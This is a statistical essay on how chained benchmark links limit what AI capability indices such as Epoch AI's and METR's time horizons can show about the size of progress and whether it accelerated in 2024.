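If shift errors are independent, a rise becomes easier to establish as the chain gets longer, even though every link adds error, so there is no limit to how far back a linked series can reach for this purpose. In the ten-link chain, k links cover 10k points of true progress with a standard error of 2√k points, so the rise is 5√k standard errors. That is 5 standard errors after one link, 10 after four and nearly 16 after ten.

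A long chain can establish a rise that none of its links could establish alone. If each link relies on one overlapping model, covers 10 points of progress and has an error of 6 points, a single link measures a rise of 10 points with a margin of 12. Two links measure 20 points with a margin of 17, and ten measure 100 with a margin of 37.

Unit errors eventually stop this improvement. With a unit error of 10% per link (τ = 0.1), the rise is 4.5 standard errors after one link, 5.9 after four and 4.9 after ten. These figures make the direction of change look less certain than it is, because unit errors alone cannot turn a rise into a fall.

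A bias is more likely to create a false rise than to hide a real one. To hide steady progress of 10 points per link, the bias would have to be −10 points per link. But if capability did not change over ten links, a bias of +1 point per link would make the chain show a statistically significant rise about 35% of the time.

Older links are often weaker, and adding a weak link can make the overall rise less certain. For example, four ordinary links might give a rise of 40 points with a standard error of 4. If a fifth link adds 10 points but has a standard error of more than 3, the total rise becomes smaller relative to its standard error. The effect is larger if the error doubles with each link back, from 2 points to 4, 8, 16 and 32. The first four links then give a rise of 40 points with a 95% margin of error of 36, which is enough to establish that scores rose. Adding the fifth increases the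 rise to 50 points but the margin to 72, so the full series no longer establishes a rise.

A chain is also less informative when there is little progress to measure. Evaluators sometimes replace a benchmark for reasons other than saturation, such as leaked questions, so a chain can gain links while capability barely changes. Even without extra links, a flat period is hard to interpret. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2 points and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year later, scores 126.5. Their 90% intervals are 9 and 7 points wide, so the index cannot show whether the frontier rose between those two releases. The rise over the longer period is clear, since Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

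### How large the rise was

For the size of the rise, unit errors set the limit. Over a long chain they give the total a standard error of about sτk^1.5/√3, where s is the progress per link. The true rise is sk. The 95% margin equals the whole rise when

1.96 × τ√(k/3) = 1, or k ≈ 0.78/τ²

This gives about 78 links at τ = 0.1 and about 9 at τ = 0.3. Both figures are rough because the formula assumes that τ√k is well below 1, but at this limit τ√k is always 0.88. If the logarithms of the conversion factors are normally distributed, the exact standard error reaches the limit at about 50 links for τ = 0.1 and between four and five for τ = 0.3. The correction at τ = 0.3 matters more in practice, since no AI series is likely to need 50 links soon.

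A margin as large as the rise is also a very weak standard. If a reader wants to know the size of the rise to within 50%, and the chain also has its usual shift errors, the reach is about 17 links at τ = 0.1. No chain meets this standard at τ = 0.3, because even one link has a margin of about 70%.

A stricter standard can also rule out short chains. With τ = 0.05, about the error per link found in the TIMSS booklets, the margin is below 25% of the rise only for chains of 4 to 14 links. In shorter chains, shift errors are too large compared with the rise, and in longer ones, unit errors have grown too much.

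The Epoch index shows how the uncertainty grows. In the version that Epoch AI extended back to December 2021, GPT-5 is fixed at 150 points and GPT-4 scores 125.8, a gap of 24 points with a 90% interval from 17 to 35. GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, scores 109.0, so its gap to GPT-5 is 41 points, with an interval from 34 to 61. GPT-5 clearly scores higher than both models, but its gap to GLaM could be about 50% larger than the central estimate.

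### Whether the rate changed

An analyst can test for a change of rate by comparing the two halves of the ten-link chain. Each half covers five links and 50 points of true progress. Shift errors give each half a standard error of 2√5, or about 4.5 points, so the difference between the halves has a standard error of √(20 + 20), or about 6.3 points.

Unit errors affect the halves unequally. An error at the first link stretches both halves by the same factor and cancels in the difference. An error at the sixth link, where the second half begins, stretches all of the second half and none of the first. Counting how many stretches of each half every error affects gives

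error of the difference ≈ s(u₂ + 2u₃ + 3u₄ + 4u₅ + 5u₆ + 4u₇ + 3u₈ + 2u₉ + u₁₀)

The squares of these weights sum to 85. With s = 10 and τ = 0.1, unit errors contribute √85, or 9.2 points, and both kinds of error together give √(40 + 85), or about 11 points. A difference between the two halves must exceed about 22 points to be clear. If the measured total is 100 points, the halves must measure about 39 and 61, so progress must appear nearly 1.6 times as fast in the second half.

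The same calculation for other lengths gives the smallest speed-up that would be clear.

| Links in the chain | Shift errors only | Shift and unit errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |

With shift errors alone, a longer chain can detect a smaller change. With unit errors, the best length is six to eight links, and no chain can reliably detect a speed-up of less than about 1.5 times. These figures assume that the analyst chose the midpoint in advance. Searching for the date that gives the largest change raises the chance of a false alarm.

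### The acceleration of 2024

The most important claim of this kind is that AI progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress rose in April of that year from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below the threshold of 2 that they had set for counting a change as a detection.

Ho and colleagues' series covers fewer than two links. The smallest clear speed-up in the table for two links is about 1.8, so 1.95 would only just qualify. If τ were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold would be about 2.0, and 1.95 would fall short. A joint fit with many parallel links should detect smaller speed-ups than this simple chain can, but Ho and colleagues also let their program choose the date of the break, which should make detection harder.

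Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, for example with 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years and each model scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. When simulated progress doubled in pace, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on noise and the period observed. The researchers therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations, not for confirming them.

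With a false-positive rate of 38%, a detection can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or 2.6. Someone who began at even odds would end with a probability of at most 72%. The simulated scores followed the scoring formula apart from random noise, so they didn't include selective reporting or changes in what the benchmarks measured, either of which could also cause false alarms in real data.

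Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on its extended index, using the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit had a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date of the break was March 2023 to August 2024.

Epoch AI obtained these intervals by randomly resampling the data and refitting the trend lines. Its description does not mention refitting the index itself. If the index stayed the same, every resample contained the same link errors, so the intervals are too narrow.

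Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test. It fitted eight kinds of trend, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, to earlier data and checked each one's predictions for the next six months. It did this for four measures: the Epoch index, METR's Time Horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML.

The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on any single measure, so the analysis could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

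### Whether a poor link could imitate the break

A shift error at one link would appear as a single jump in the series, while a unit error would alter the rate of change for as long as the series relied on the new benchmarks.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models starts in September 2024, 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. A shift error could account for some or all of that gap. But one shift error cannot explain why the reasoning line then rises faster, gaining about 25 points by June 2026, when the non-reasoning line would have gained only 11 at its own slope.

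A unit error would have to make the new points look more than twice as large as the old ones. If the typical error is 10% per link, an error that large is very unlikely to occur by chance. Even if the typical error is 25%, the earlier estimate for nine models on a steep benchmark, the unit error would be about three times that size. The index also fits 41 benchmarks jointly, so no single link is likely to control the slope.

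The early rate of progress is the less certain side of the comparison. GPT-4 came out 15 months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and is 3.8 points lower, which gives a rate of 3 points a year. The next 20 points, up to GPT-5, took less than 14 months, a rate of nearly 18 points a year. If GPT-4's true position were at the bottom of its current interval, the earlier rate would be about 7 points a year, and the later rate would still be more than twice as fast. If it were at the bottom of the wider interval in the extended version, the earlier rate would be 12 points a year, and the later rate would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

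Lewis (2026) suggests in *General capability* that the newer benchmarks may have shifted what the scale measures towards the strengths of reasoning models. This is a more serious rival explanation than one poor link. A joint fit would not average out such a shift, because it would affect many links at once.

Lewis finds some support in the other measures. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no join between older and newer tests, shows no acceleration. The mathematics index combines an older test with newer ones that separate models more sharply, and Lewis tentatively sees a smaller bend in it than in the main index.

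However, WeirdML is weak evidence against a general acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The test also gives models just five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted, so progress may have sped up on most programming and mathematics tasks but not on this one. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that showed an acceleration are concentrated in those two fields, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models.

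### How independent the other measures are

People usually answer doubts about the links by saying that METR's Time Horizon, which is measured in human working time, shows a similar change. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons doubled about every 7 months on the original trend and about every 3.5 months from 2024 on. It cites the Epoch index as a cross-check.

The two series agree closely. Ho and colleagues estimated that a model with capability C has a time horizon proportional to e^(3.69C). Under this conversion, their rates of 0.352 and 0.689 units a year correspond to doublings every 6.4 and 3.3 months. Because they fitted the conversion to METR's data, the doubling times should partly match METR's, but the fit does not guarantee that the ratio between the two periods will also be similar. Other estimates agree less well. Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up in METR's series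 starting in October 2024, and a 90% speed-up in its own index starting in April of that year.

Lewis argues that METR's series may have the same flaw as the index. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single actions in software work, from a set called SWAA, and most of the rest are longer tasks from a set called HCAST. METR's trend bends upwards at about the point where models had solved a quarter of the tasks and moved from SWAA to HCAST.

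Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because a model has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose one model completes each step 90% of the time and another 95%. Their success rates differ by 5 percentage points on a one-step task, but by 25 points on a task of ten independent steps (35% and 60%). Steady improvement could therefore look faster once longer tasks determine the score.

Lewis also points out that, oddly, changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%. This can happen if a single curve has to fit two sets of tasks that need different slopes.

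In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-examined METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's standard method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the standard estimates did.

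This flat stretch covers the period of the disputed break. METR's time-horizon estimates run from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024. In that range, a small gain in ability could look like a large gain in time horizon.

However, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the horizons from a standard straight-line fit, so the flat stretch alone probably did not create the bend. This does not settle Lewis's objection, because they assumed that all tasks separate models equally sharply.

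The trend also depends on the success rate chosen. METR's main figures are for tasks that a model completes half the time. A comment on *METR Time Horizons* describes a different pattern at 80%, with little progress after GPT-4, a rapid rise as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. The rapid rise would then be a one-time jump rather than a lasting change in the rate of progress.

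Progress on programming and mathematics benchmarks probably sped up in 2024. The change has lasted too long to be explained by a single shift error and is too large to be explained by the ordinary unit error of one link. But METR's series is not fully independent confirmation, and the estimated factor of two could be well off if newer tasks favour newer models.

### Claims about the newest models

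Claims that progress has sped up again are harder to judge, because they depend on one or two models at the end of a series. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examined such a claim in spring 2026. Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be on trend on the Epoch index, but on Anthropic's version it represented about six months of progress in two. Todd's best guess at the reason was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. A reader pointed out that the Epoch figure was converted from Anthropic's data, so the two results were not separate measurements.

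Todd also heard that Anthropic had mistakenly set the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points instead of the June release. The October version scores 134.3 on the Epoch index. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, a true gap of 15.7 points became 20, which stretched every distance by 27%. A model that belonged at 160 would have scored 162.7. The stretching would not change the ratio between two rates within Anthropic's series, but it would make the newest Claude model look too far ahead on Epoch AI's trend line.

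A more recent claim also uses a linked scale. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. According to the website Globaia, the benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's version of the index, and METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. The estimates for those models are the most likely to change as more data become available.

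### How many links there are since 2019

The number of links needed to span 2019 to 2026 depends on how much frontier capability rose and how much of that rise each benchmark adds to the series. If the frontier improved by 0.352 units a year from the start of 2019 to April 2024 and by 0.689 a year from then to the end of 2026, it rose by about 3.7 units. Benchmarks with a slope of 4 that share a third of their range add about 1.0 unit each, so the series would need about four links. It would need two with a slope of 2, and seven or eight with a slope of 8.

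Release dates give a similar number of links. One possible chain from Ho and colleagues' published list runs from WinoGrande (2019) through MMLU (2020) and GPQA Diamond (2023) to FrontierMath (2025). That chain has three links, and a test released since then would add a fourth.

Four links make a short chain compared with the others in this section. If the errors are the same size as in the ten-link chain, four links are enough to establish the rise beyond doubt, measure its size to within about 34%, and detect a speed-up of 1.6 times or more. Eight links would still give the size to within 38%.

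### Weak old links are the tighter limit

One poor link can increase a chain's relative error more than several extra good links. Suppose the scale is fixed at the new end of a four-link chain, and the oldest link has a shift error of 6 points and a unit error of 30%. The standard error of the total progress rises from 17% to 23% of that total, whereas doubling the chain to eight ordinary links would raise it only to 19%. The four links together would still show a clear rise, but the oldest stretch alone would measure 10 points of progress with a standard error of about 7, too imprecise to show whether capability rose in those years.

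The real network is also thinnest in its early years. Ho and colleagues list only seven benchmarks released from 2020 to 2023, compared with 22 from 2024 and 2025. When Epoch AI extended its index, it found only two usable models at the frontier in 2019 and 2020, and left those years out.

In the extended index, DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, and Llama 3.1-8B, a small model released in July 2024, both have intervals 27 points wide, so age is not the direct cause of the uncertainty. Both models are far below the scale's fixed points, in a range where few current benchmarks are informative. Testing more weak models, even recent ones, on several of the old benchmarks would therefore strengthen the old links, though recent models may have trained on the old questions.

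Researchers could also retest the models of the time, but most of the strongest ones are unavailable. Epoch AI lists Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG, Chinchilla and PaLM, all from December 2021 to April 2022, as never released, so outside researchers have only the scores that the developers chose to publish. GPT-NeoX-20B, from April 2022, has downloadable weights, but it is 27 points below PaLM on the index. Retesting it would improve the links between old benchmarks but would not make PaLM's position much more certain.
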